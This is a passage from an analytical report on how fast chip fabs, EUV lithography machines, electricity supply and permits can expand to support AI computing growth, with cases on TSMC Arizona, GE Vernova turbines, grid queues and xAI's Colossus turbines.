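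*No Permits No Fabs*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, shows a smaller gap in an older and much larger sample of 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. TrendForce, a market research firm, gives the study's average times from groundbreaking to production.

| Place | Average time from groundbreaking to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days |
| South Korea | 620 days |
| Taiwan | 654 days |
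| World | 682 days |
| United States | 736 days |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days |

Counting from groundbreaking, CSET found that American fabs took only 82 days longer than Taiwanese ones. This count leaves out most of the time that permits and design take. Because CSET's averages include many older fabs that were simpler than today's, they could also hide a recent slowdown.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's campus in Phoenix, Arizona, now has fabs at almost every stage.

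| Arizona fab | Latest stage | First tools | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | In production | – | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second | Installing tools | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Third | Under construction | September 2027 (planned) | – |
| Fourth | Site preparation (July 2026) | – | – |
| Fifth | Groundbreaking (December 2026) | – | No public date |

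TSMC's first Arizona fab took less than four years to build and start up, which is still slow by Taiwanese standards. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, describes construction as five years old in July 2026, and Focus Taiwan dates commercial production to the end of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* gives a figure of nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, which looks too long unless the count starts with TSMC's announcement in 2020. It attributes the long build to labor problems, soaring costs and cultural barriers.

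TSMC reportedly wants later Arizona fabs to take about two years, now that it knows which contractors are reliable. The second fab is an imperfect test of that goal. Its building was complete in April 2026, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but the first tools weren't due until the fourth quarter. Fitting out the cleanroom, a shortage of tools or both could explain the wait. TSMC expects volume production about three quarters after the first tools arrive. If the third fab keeps to the same pace, it will start volume production around the middle of 2028.

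TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona chip factory (fab) on December 4, 2026, and has given no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) reports plans for six to more than ten fabs for advanced logic chips (processors rather than memory).

Building several fabs at once lets output grow quickly even if each takes years. In *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October earnings call, Zhang (2026) quotes Wei as saying the company has nearly 25 projects under construction worldwide. TSMC's capital budget rose by about half in 2026, to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Zhang reports that analysts on average forecast $75 billion for 2027 and UBS forecasts $90 billion, so growth would slow to between 21% and 45%.

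TSMC is also getting more output from its existing fabs. It is converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer work, moving orders between production lines and closing two old fabs to free up space. These measures take much less time than building new fabs, but TSMC will run out of old tools to convert and floor space to free up.

### Why lithography machines are slow to multiply

Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits on a chip. Inside each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

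The German company Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of the mirrors. Their surfaces must be accurate to a fraction of a nanometer, and polishing, coating and measuring them takes months. An older EUV model needs a particular Zeiss component, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that ASML would be "sold out" of the model once its stock of the component was gone.

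Testing and installation add more time. ASML assembles a machine, tests it, takes it apart for shipping and puts it back together in the customer's fab, where engineers have to align it again. Workers learn much of this by working on earlier machines alongside experienced colleagues, and written instructions can't fully replace that. So a company can't double its number of experienced technicians in a year, even if its orders double.

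Even so, ASML is expanding quickly for a maker of such complicated equipment. ASML (2026) expects to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, over 50% more than in 2025. It plans to make 30% more in 2027, or about 85. In July it was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110, which it can reach without new cleanroom space.

In July, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company had the capacity to meet demand. By October, he expected supply to fall short in 2027 and 2028, and some customers were asking about orders for 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML is now looking for ways to exceed 110. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that the company began building a second major campus in Eindhoven in September, but new buildings will probably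 add little to output before 2028.

TSMC, however, said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans far ahead with its tool suppliers. It may have secured its machines early, leaving other chip makers to face the shortage. Its statement may also be out of date, because ASML's customers have raised their forecasts since then.

### How much growth the machines allow

The wafer capacity ASML adds each year is growing faster than the number of machines it ships, because newer models process more wafers per hour. Dassen expects the machines shipped in 2027 to add about 45% more capacity than those shipped in 2026, with only 30% more machines. Upgrades to older machines will add more. But newer chips also need more EUV exposures per wafer. If each wafer needed 10% more exposures, the 45% gain would shrink to 32%.

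Chip output also depends on the total number of machines in service, which grows more slowly than annual sales. If chip makers had 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026 and retire none, adding 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 would bring the total to 560, growth of 23% a year. With faster machines and upgrades, EUV capacity might grow by around 30% a year.

AI chip production can grow faster than that for a while by taking capacity from other chips. Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by the end of the decade implies growth of roughly 70% a year. If EUV capacity grows by 30% and AI's use of it by 70%, AI's share rises by about 31% a year. AI brings in about a third of TSMC's revenue. Taking that as a rough guide to its share of EUV capacity, AI would use all of it after

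ln 3 / ln(1.7/1.3) ≈ 4.1 years.

Sales of AI computing have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If AI's use of EUV machines grew by 70% a year, the computing from each unit of EUV capacity would have to rise by 47% a year to sustain that growth (2.5/1.7 ≈ 1.47). Once AI could take no more capacity from phones and computers, its use of the machines would grow by only 30% a year. With the same 47% improvement, AI computing would then grow about 1.9-fold a year (1.3 × 1.47), still doubling roughly every 13 months.

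Better manufacturing processes will supply only a small part of the 47%. TSMC's next major process, A14, should enter volume production in 2028, about three years after the 2-nanometer process. TSMC says A14 will fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area and use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. That works out to yearly gains of about 6% in circuitry per area and 10% to 13% in computing per watt. The rest of the 47% has to come from chip design, simpler arithmetic and faster connections between chips.

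High-NA EUV machines, a new generation of lithography, won't help TSMC much before the end of the decade. They can print finer details in one exposure, where current machines may need several. Intel already uses them for some layers of a laptop processor, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). But Zhang reports that TSMC plans to wait until 2030, when Wei expects the machines to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

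### Advanced packaging

Packaging plants are easier to add than leading-edge fabs. The wiring that connects a processor to its memory is much coarser than the circuits inside the chips, so packaging lines don't need EUV machines. TSMC is spending about $6 billion to $13 billion, or 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, on packaging, testing, mask making and a few other things.

Chip packages keep getting bigger. A lithography machine can print up to 8.58 square centimeters in one exposure. Zhang reports that TSMC mass-produces packages with five times that area and is developing versions with nine and 14 times that area. By area alone, a standard 30-centimeter wafer has room for 16 of the current packages but only five of the largest, and fewer in practice because rectangles waste space on a round wafer. TSMC is developing rectangular panels to keep the cost down. Until these are ready,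 packaging capacity has to grow faster than the number of packages.

### What AI already does in chip making

AI's clearest measured effects have been in chip design. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that their system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Other researchers dispute whether its layouts are better than those from commercial software. Google's result, like Nvidia's Vera tests, covers only part of the design work, and finishing a design faster helps little if it then has to wait for space in a fab.

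AI chips also help prepare masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine projects onto the wafer. Light blurs such tiny patterns, so engineers calculate distorted masks that will print the right shapes. Nvidia said in 2024 that 350 systems using its H100 chips could replace 40,000 ordinary computer systems in this work.

Inside the fab, automated vehicles on ceiling tracks carry wafers between tools, and software decides which batch goes next. Chip makers rarely publish how much this automation or machine learning adds to output. TSMC credits its "manufacturing excellence" with producing more wafers from existing fabs, but doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary engineering.

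The yield table suggests that, for an 8 cm² chip, using better process control to get from 0.3 to 0.1 defects per cm² a year earlier would be worth far more than any improvement to a mature process. At 0.05 defects per cm², even perfect yield would raise output by only half, and that gain could not be repeated.

AI does little to speed up the physical work. It doesn't make concrete cure sooner, connect tools to pipes or polish mirrors, and each wafer still has to go through hundreds of steps. At the midpoints of Wei's ranges, a fab takes two and a half years to build and another one and a half to ramp up. If AI halved the ramp, it would cut nine months from the four-year total. By Exyte's figures, building an American fab as quickly as a Taiwanese one would save twice as much time, 18 months, without any new technology.

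### A slow stage inside the loop

Leading-edge fabs are better described as a slow stage inside the loop than as a slow sector outside it. They are slow in the sense that better AI has so far done little to speed up their construction. But chipmakers and their suppliers, unlike planning councils, respond to money. Demand for AI has persuaded TSMC to raise its investment by half in one year and ASML to plan for 110 machines. Fabs also already use some of the loop's own products, as the mask calculations show.

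Even if AI never speeds up this stage, people will still add fabs and machines as fast as they can hire, train and build. Computing could then keep growing at roughly the 1.9-fold rate above as long as chip designs kept improving at the same pace. If AI and robots took over more of the work, the 30% growth in EUV capacity could rise. As in von Neumann's model, effort would then move to whatever is scarcest, in this case mirrors and tool installation before more chip design.

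There is little sign of such a speedup yet. TSMC now plans to start volume production at its second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2027, where it had earlier said "the second half" of that year, a gain of one quarter at most. ASML attributes its higher output to a stronger supply chain and better use of its cleanrooms.

Experience in running chip factories may be the hardest thing to add. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success* reports that over 90% of TSMC's capacity and 87% of its employees are in Taiwan, and the company puts its newest processes there to keep production close to research. TSMC is also discussing whether it could use Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. Wei told investors that different forms of cooperation were possible but that TSMC would have to run the fab, so a rich newcomer may find it easier to pay for a factory than to operate one.

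AI could help spread that experience by directing workers, as Davidson and Hadshar propose. This would be especially valuable in a fab whose staff had never run one. The AI would first have to learn from skilled technicians at companies such as TSMC, ASML and Zeiss, which guard their methods closely.

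## How fast electricity supply can be added

Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by the end of the decade matters only if the chips' owners can power them. Official forecasts assume far less power use. In its main forecast, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centers of all kinds to use about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). That is an average of 108 gigawatts over the year, up from 55. The IEA's newest forecast for 2030 is slightly higher, at roughly 1,000 TWh or 114 gigawatts, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

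That would raise data centers' share of the world's electricity use from 1.7% to about 3%. Their share is larger in the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centers had used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, an average of 20 gigawatts. It projected that they would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028, or 37 to 66 gigawatts.

The IEA's forecast may well be too low. It has barely changed since 2025, when the agency's *Energy demand from AI* put data centers' electricity use in 2030 at 945 TWh. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025, but the IEA expects it only to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. If it kept growing 50% a year, these sites alone would use almost 1,200 TWh in 2030. The IEA also expects companies to add about 20 gigawatts of AI servers in 2030, while Patel puts chip output at 20 to 30 gigawatts already in 2026.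 The IEA expects slower growth partly because of shortages of memory, turbines and grid connections, so its forecast is weak evidence of how much electricity AI companies would use if they could get it.

### More than the world now adds

If chip makers reach 200 gigawatts of chips a year, and the chips draw three-quarters of their rated power on average, each year's chips would use about 1,300 TWh a year, not counting cooling. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by about 1,100 TWh, or 3.8%, in 2027. Renewable generation should grow by around 1,000 TWh a year through 2030, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*.

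AI at Patel's ceiling would need more new electricity each year than the whole world now adds, and world supply would have to grow by 7% to 8% a year instead of about 4%. Retiring old chips would reduce the required growth somewhat. Electricity use has grown that fast in individual countries before. It rose about 7% a year in the United States in the 1960s and about 12% a year in China between 2000 and 2010. But that growth took place over a decade or more, with factories and workforces that grew along with demand.

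### Six ways to power a gigawatt

The table compares the main ways to power a one-gigawatt site. The figures for engines and fuel cells are especially rough, and none of the gas or fuel cell costs include spare units.

| Source | Lead time in 2026 | Cost | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 5 to 10 years in many places | From about $60 per megawatt-hour in the cheapest states | Transformers, power lines, approval to connect |
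| Large gas turbines | About 5 years | $1,450 to $1,650 per kilowatt | Places in the makers' order books |
| Small gas turbines and gas engines | Roughly 1.5 to 3 years | $1,700 to $2,500 per kilowatt | Factory output, turbine blades |
| Fuel cells | Months for small orders | $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt | Factory output |
| Solar with batteries | 1 to 2 years after approval | About $7,200 per kilowatt of steady power | Land, backup for cloudy weeks |
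| New nuclear | Around 2030 for the first small reactors, about 10 years for large ones | $4,000 to $10,000 per kilowatt, and more at recent American plants | Experienced builders, licenses |

Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, have a short lead time, but limited production restricts how much power they can add. Bloom Energy, the largest supplier for data centers, planned to be making 2 gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, and one large site would take half of that.

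The solar figure is for a sunny place where panels average a quarter of their rated output. Supplying a steady gigawatt there takes 4 gigawatts of panels, plus perhaps 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night. At $1 per watt and $200 per kilowatt-hour, the panels and batteries cost $7.2 billion, about a fifth of the data center's price. At six acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 24,000 acres, 27 times the area of the Abilene site.

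A site that makes its own power also needs spare generators, because turbines break down and need maintenance. Take 50-megawatt turbines that each work 95% of the time and fail independently:

- With 20 turbines, just enough for a gigawatt, all of them are running only 36% of the time.
- With 24, the site falls short for about 52 hours a year.
- With 27, it falls short for about 19 minutes a year.

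The third option means buying 35% more capacity than the site uses. The IEA estimates that sites need 30% to 70% extra, with less reliable turbines requiring more. Spare turbines don't help if the gas pipeline breaks, because every turbine would stop at once.

The spares make on-site gas power expensive. It costs roughly $200 per megawatt-hour if the turbines work only 85% of the time, compared with $60 for the cheapest grid power. For a one-gigawatt site running at 70% of capacity, the difference is about $860 million a year. But leaving the chips idle for six months costs at least $3.9 billion, so opening six months sooner would cover the premium for four and a half years.

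Few on-site plants are far along. Developers have plans for over 100 gigawatts of on-site gas power, mostly in the United States, but satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the American projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. After allowing for spare generators, that would serve 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand and cover 6% to 13% of the growth in American data center capacity. Patel expects on-site power, including fuel cells and solar as well as gas, to supply about half of new capacity by then. Including those other sources explains part of the difference between the two forecasts, but reaching half would still require far more construction than the satellite images show.

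### Turbine makers change their minds

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. Together, the leading makers can produce about 50 to 60 gigawatts a year. Orders rose 70% in 2025, partly because of data centers, but utilities also wanted turbines to power factories and electric heating and to replace old plants.

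Gas turbine makers were slow to respond because American electricity use had hardly grown for almost two decades and they remembered the collapse of the early-2000s boom. In the autumn of 2025, Utility Dive reported that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, did not yet see a reason to go beyond 20 gigawatts a year. Yet buyers in the United States were already paying around $2,500 per kilowatt.

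Within a year GE Vernova had changed its plans. Its orders and paid reservations for gas turbines grew from 62 to 83 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025 and reached 116 gigawatts by the middle of 2026, according to GE Vernova (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it signed contracts for 20 gigawatts and shipped 3. It now plans to make 24 gigawatts a year in 2028 and 30 in 2030 by installing new machinery in its existing factories. Customers' deposits will pay for the machinery. Siemens Energy plans to increase its annual output from 17 gigawatts in 2024 to 30 between 2028 and 2030, also without expanding its factories, and Mitsubishi plans a 30% increase.

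These expansions are large for the turbine industry but small for the AI loop. Going from 20 to 30 gigawatts in four years means growing 11% a year. GE Vernova expects that by the end of 2026 it will have sold most of its capacity through 2030, so a large turbine ordered today would probably arrive in 2031. Its prices on orders in the first half of 2026 were also over 20% higher than in the previous quarter.

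AI companies could get turbines faster by taking them from other buyers. Data centers account for about 20% of the gigawatts GE Vernova has under contract. If they went from buying a fifth of its output in 2026 to all of it in 2030, the capacity they receive each year would rise from 4 gigawatts to 30, growing about 65% annually. After that, it could grow only as fast as GE Vernova's total output. Even 65% is unrealistic, because utilities and other customers have already reserved most of those turbines, and many of these customers need the power themselves. Some of the utilities' turbines will supply data centers through the grid anyway.

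The established turbine makers are still somewhat cautious. GE Vernova expects to have sold more than half of its 2031 output by the end of 2026. But in July Strazik thought it too early to say when the company would sell its 2032 output, according to EUCI, which trains people in the power industry. A factory built only for AI would have to keep selling turbines well past 2032. Newcomers are bolder. Boom Supersonic, a start-up that develops aircraft, wants to make 2 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2028.

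### Transformers and switchgear

Grid power and most on-site power also need transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which connects circuits and cuts them off when something goes wrong. A large transformer takes two to three years to arrive after it is ordered. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova are among the biggest makers. Their factories depend on a special magnetic steel that few mills produce and on skilled workers who wind the coils partly by hand.

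Makers of transformers and switchgear are also expanding at a moderate pace. Siemens Energy has raised its transformer capacity by 20%. GE Vernova bought full control of the transformer maker Prolec, and in the first half of 2026 it took $800 million in American transformer orders that its factories abroad will fill. After adding shifts and robots, GE Vernova expects to ship about 10,500 units of one common type of switchgear in 2026, 17% more than in 2025. Data centers ordered over $5 billion of electrical equipment from GE Vernova in the first half of 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

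Solid-state transformers may eventually relieve part of the shortage, because they use fast electronic switches and so need much less of the magnetic steel. GE Vernova has built a 5-megawatt prototype for one of the large cloud companies. A one-gigawatt site would need at least 200 of that size, and nobody yet makes them in such numbers. They would also shift some demand to silicon carbide chips, which are in limited supply too.

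### Solar panels and batteries

Solar panel makers, unlike gas turbine makers, have expanded too much. The world's factories can make more than 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, but buyers install roughly 600. If panels average 15% of their rated output, using the other 400 gigawatts of manufacturing capacity could add 60 gigawatts of average power each year. A year's worth of new gas turbines would supply about as much if they ran nonstop.

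Solar generation has grown 26% a year, doubling about every three years, and accounts for over 60% of the growth in the world's electricity generation. It can grow this quickly because a panel is a small, standard product. Makers can copy a production line, and they learn from each new line how to make the next one cheaper. Large turbines are made in much smaller numbers and depend on blades from a few specialized foundries.

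Batteries share these advantages. They also store solar power for the evening and smooth out sudden changes in a data center's demand. These changes happen because thousands of chips in a training run start and stop together. In one documented case, a block of servers went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, far too fast for a gas turbine to follow. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, up from about 5 in 2025, which is growth of 32% to 38% a year.

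American developers can't make full use of this, because China has most of the world's solar factories and US tariffs make Chinese equipment more expensive. China also has about 99% of the capacity to make lithium iron phosphate batteries, the usual type for storing electricity. Solar panels also produce nothing at night, so a developer who needs power around the clock has to add batteries and some kind of backup. Wind, solar and batteries can match about 80% of a data center's use hour by hour at a reasonable cost, but the last 20% is much more expensive.

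### China builds faster

China shows how fast a country can add power when it makes the equipment itself. In 2024 it added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States added about 50. Over 80% of the Chinese total was solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than gas or nuclear plants, so these figures overstate the difference in added electricity supply.

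Electricity use is a fairer comparison. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that it will grow 5.5% in China in 2026 and close to 2% in the United States. Because China already uses more than twice as much electricity, its average demand is rising by roughly 65 gigawatts a year, compared with about 10 in the United States. If American AI data centers reached 100 gigawatts by 2030, the high end of Ostrovsky's range, the country's electricity use would have to grow several times as fast as it does now.

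The gap reflects choices as well as physical limits. China kept adding electricity supply while American demand was flat, and Chinese suppliers grew along with it. Electricity is growing fastest in China, but most of the world's large AI sites are in the United States, and American export controls limit China's access to the best chips.

### Cutting back at busy times

Utilities build enough plants and power lines for the busiest hours of the year, so part of the grid is unused the rest of the time. A 2025 Duke University study estimated that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand. The researchers compared hourly electricity use with each region's past seasonal peaks. They assumed that a region could serve a constant new load whenever total demand stayed below the old peak, and that the new users would cut back when it would otherwise go higher.

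The required cuts are small. Reducing annual use by 0.25% equals shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, or running at three-quarters power for 88 hours. Data centers may be able to make the partial cut. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, software from the start-up Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 Nvidia chips by a quarter for three hours, delaying less urgent work and keeping the rest within agreed performance limits. But 256 chips is a tiny cluster, and a training run that uses a whole site may be harder to slow down.

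Cost shouldn't be the obstacle. At $7.8 billion a year for a one-gigawatt site, losing 0.25% of its computing costs about $20 million a year. A six-month wait for power costs about $3.9 billion, or 200 times as much. An owner could also install batteries to cover the cuts without slowing the chips. Enough batteries to run the whole site for four hours would cost $800 million at the price used above, still far less than the wait.

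The more serious objections concern the grid. The Duke study didn't check whether power lines and substations could carry the extra load, and a region with spare power plants can still have a full line into the county where a developer wants to build. Plants that run more hours also have less time for maintenance. SemiAnalysis' finding that American grids have almost no spare capacity doesn't contradict the study, because it concerns peak hours, when the Duke study assumes that data centers cut back. But it does mean that a utility has to be certain they will, through either direct control over the load or a binding contract. Otherwise, it would have to build for the full demand.

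Flexible demand is useful mainly because it could be available sooner than new turbines or power lines. However, the gain would come only once. After data centers had used up the spare capacity available when other demand was low, each further gigawatt would need deeper cuts in power use or new equipment.

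## Permits, grid connection and local consent

New data centers, power plants and power lines need permission as well as equipment. A developer in the United States has to deal with a city or county, a utility, a state environmental agency and sometimes the federal government.

### From zoning to a live connection

The table lists the main approvals in roughly the order developers apply for them. The times are approximate and vary greatly by location.

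| Approval | Who decides | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning or special-use permit | City or county | 3 to 12 months, or none if the land already has the right zoning |
| Grid study and utility agreement | Utility, often with the regional grid operator | 1 to 3 years, then the wait for lines and equipment |
| Federal environmental review | A federal agency, if the project needs its land, money or permit | Up to 1 year for a short review, 2 for a full one |
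| Wetlands permit | Army Corps of Engineers | 2 to 3 months for minor damage, a year or more for major damage |
| Air permit | State or local agency | 3 to 6 months for backup generators, 12 to 18 for a large gas plant |
| Building permits | City or county | 1 to 6 months, then inspections until opening |

Many data centers on private land need no federal environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires one only when a federal agency has a decision to make, such as whether to lease land or let a builder fill a wetland. California, New York and some other states require their own reviews.

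Most of these steps can run in parallel. Suppose zoning takes 9 months, building permits another 3, an air permit 12 and a grid connection 36. One after another, they would take five years. If a developer applied for zoning, the air permit and the grid connection on the same day, the wait would be three years. For the last two, the developer would be waiting only for the grid, so faster zoning wouldn't help. With on-site power instead of a grid connection, the wait would fall to one year, and a slow air permit could then delay the project.

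The air permit is also hard to speed up. Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it starts building a major source of pollution. The permitting agency has up to a year to decide once the application is complete, and it has to let the public comment.

### What has changed for chip factories

Chip factories, or fabs, use many hazardous chemicals and often need a major air permit too. John VerWey's 2021 study for CSET found that the average time to build an American fab rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. VerWey partly blamed environmental permitting and proposed a fast track for fabs. Newer fabs are also larger and more complicated, so permits can't explain the whole increase.

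In 2022 Congress made fabs eligible for a program that coordinates federal permits on a public timetable. But accepting subsidies under that year's CHIPS Act could trigger a NEPA review, so in October 2024 Congress exempted many subsidized fabs, including those that started construction by the end of 2024. The exemption didn't help Micron, which announced a huge memory factory near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022 and broke ground only in January 2026, after a joint federal and state review.

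Fabs still need air permits. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would let companies start building the non-emitting parts of a plant before they get the permit. This could save months without changing any pollution limit.

### Waiting to join the grid

Power plants and large electricity users usually apply to join the grid through separate processes, and a delay in either can hold up a data center. Even if its own connection is ready, the region may not have enough power plants to supply it.

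When a developer applies to connect a power plant, engineers simulate the grid with the plant running and check whether any line would overload, both normally and after another line fails. The developer may have to pay for upgrades. If it drops out, other applicants may have to pay for them, and the engineers may have to redo part of the study.

*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), an annual report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tracks power plants waiting to connect to the grid. The July 2026 edition, as summarized by the American Public Power Association, counted 2,061 gigawatts of plants and storage in the queues, 10% less than a year earlier. Most of that capacity will never be built. By the end of 2025, 13% of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020 was running, and developers had withdrawn 75%. If 13% of today's queue were built, it would add about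 270 gigawatts, or a little over five years of construction at the American pace of 2024.

The median applicant in 2025 waited well over three years for a connection agreement, and more than five to start operating. There are signs of improvement. Several grid operators signed a record volume of agreements in 2025, and Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts the queue at 1,919 gigawatts at the end of June. But the queue has shrunk mainly because developers gave up on projects, including more than 750 gigawatts of capacity in 2025.

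High prices haven't brought in much new supply either. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that three years of maximum prices brought in almost no new supply, and only 525 megawatts in the latest auction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because PJM caps the price and the latest auction was for 2028, which is too soon for most new plants to be built.

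### New federal rules for large users

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write a national rule for connecting users of 20 megawatts or more to the grid. FERC regulates transmission between states but had historically declined to regulate customer connections.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules for large users or propose changes within 60 days, a more cautious approach than issuing a national rule. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders changed no rules and let the operators ask for up to 90 more days. Howland's (2026) *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* reports that grid operators filed the main proposals on November 16.

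PJM (2026) proposes to study power plants and large users together, in one year instead of two, and to require earlier proof that a project is serious. It has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, which would mean a decision by mid-March 2027, almost 17 months after Wright's letter. The plan would shorten the study but not the wait for new lines. Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that combining the queues would slow both plants and customers.

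PJM tried to make large users more flexible with a plan that would let it cut power to those that hadn't brought matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). But FERC has approved an interruptible service for large users in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains. According to Foley & Lardner, they can use it for up to seven years. A contract like this could let data centers use the grid's spare capacity while they wait for upgrades.

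### Voters and data centers

Data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from PJM's latest auction, according to its independent market monitor. Other customers pay much of that cost. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' main worries.

Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers in the November 2026 midterm elections, and they sided against data centers in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities, including Conneaut and Defiance, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five more banned all data centers. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data center construction. Some of the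 measures in Illinois were only advisory.

The bans cover little land. The United States has more than 38,000 counties, cities and townships, so 40 defeats are about one in a thousand. The votes also took place where opponents had already organized. But far fewer communities have a strong transmission line, a gas pipeline and enough land nearby, and the Ohio poll suggests that opposition extends well beyond the places that voted.

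Local opposition blocked or delayed many data center projects in 2025. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed by March of that year, and another $98 billion blocked or delayed over the next three months. In August, St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. The same month, a judge voided the rezoning of about 2,000 acres in Prince William County, Virginia, because the county hadn't given proper public notice.

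Totals like these overstate the computing lost, because a blocked project may still go ahead at another site or with a different design. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 and said it would look for another in the area. The city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data center that would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water. Nobody publishes a reliable count of how many blocked projects move and how many are abandoned.

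### Colossus

xAI shows how fast a data center can open if its owner waits for neither the grid nor a full air permit. In 2024 xAI put its first Colossus data center in a former appliance factory in Memphis, which saved it from having to construct a building. It says it had 100,000 Nvidia chips running after 122 days. To make up for the site's small grid connection, it ran more than 30 temporary gas turbines under a 364-day provision, according to the Tri-State Defender.

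The county health department approved 15 permanent turbines with pollution controls on July 2, 2025, about a year after the site opened. The department had received over 1,000 public comments (Hardiman, 2025, *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit*). A local group and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, appealed two weeks later. The appeal took five months, and the data center was already running when the county's air pollution board upheld the permit in December by 6 votes to 1.

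For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis and most of the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that Mississippi had decided portable turbines could run for up to a year without an air permit. The NAACP says in its legal complaint that xAI installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025. By July 2026 state regulators had counted 69, with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to the state's largest power plants. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a lower count from regulators' emails. The NAACP and other groups have appealed a permit that Mississippi issued for 41 turbines.

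The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters after giving 60 days' notice. The NAACP gave notice on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later, on April 14. In May it asked the judge to shut the turbines down until they had permits, arguing that machines over 100 feet long and weighing 200,000 pounds are not "mobile" (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that the plant emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*).

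In June the Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's Grok was one of only four frontier models able to support national security work. The judge rejected the department's request on October 20 and xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30, according to Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP. The rulings let the suit go ahead but don't settle what penalty or shutdown xAI might face.

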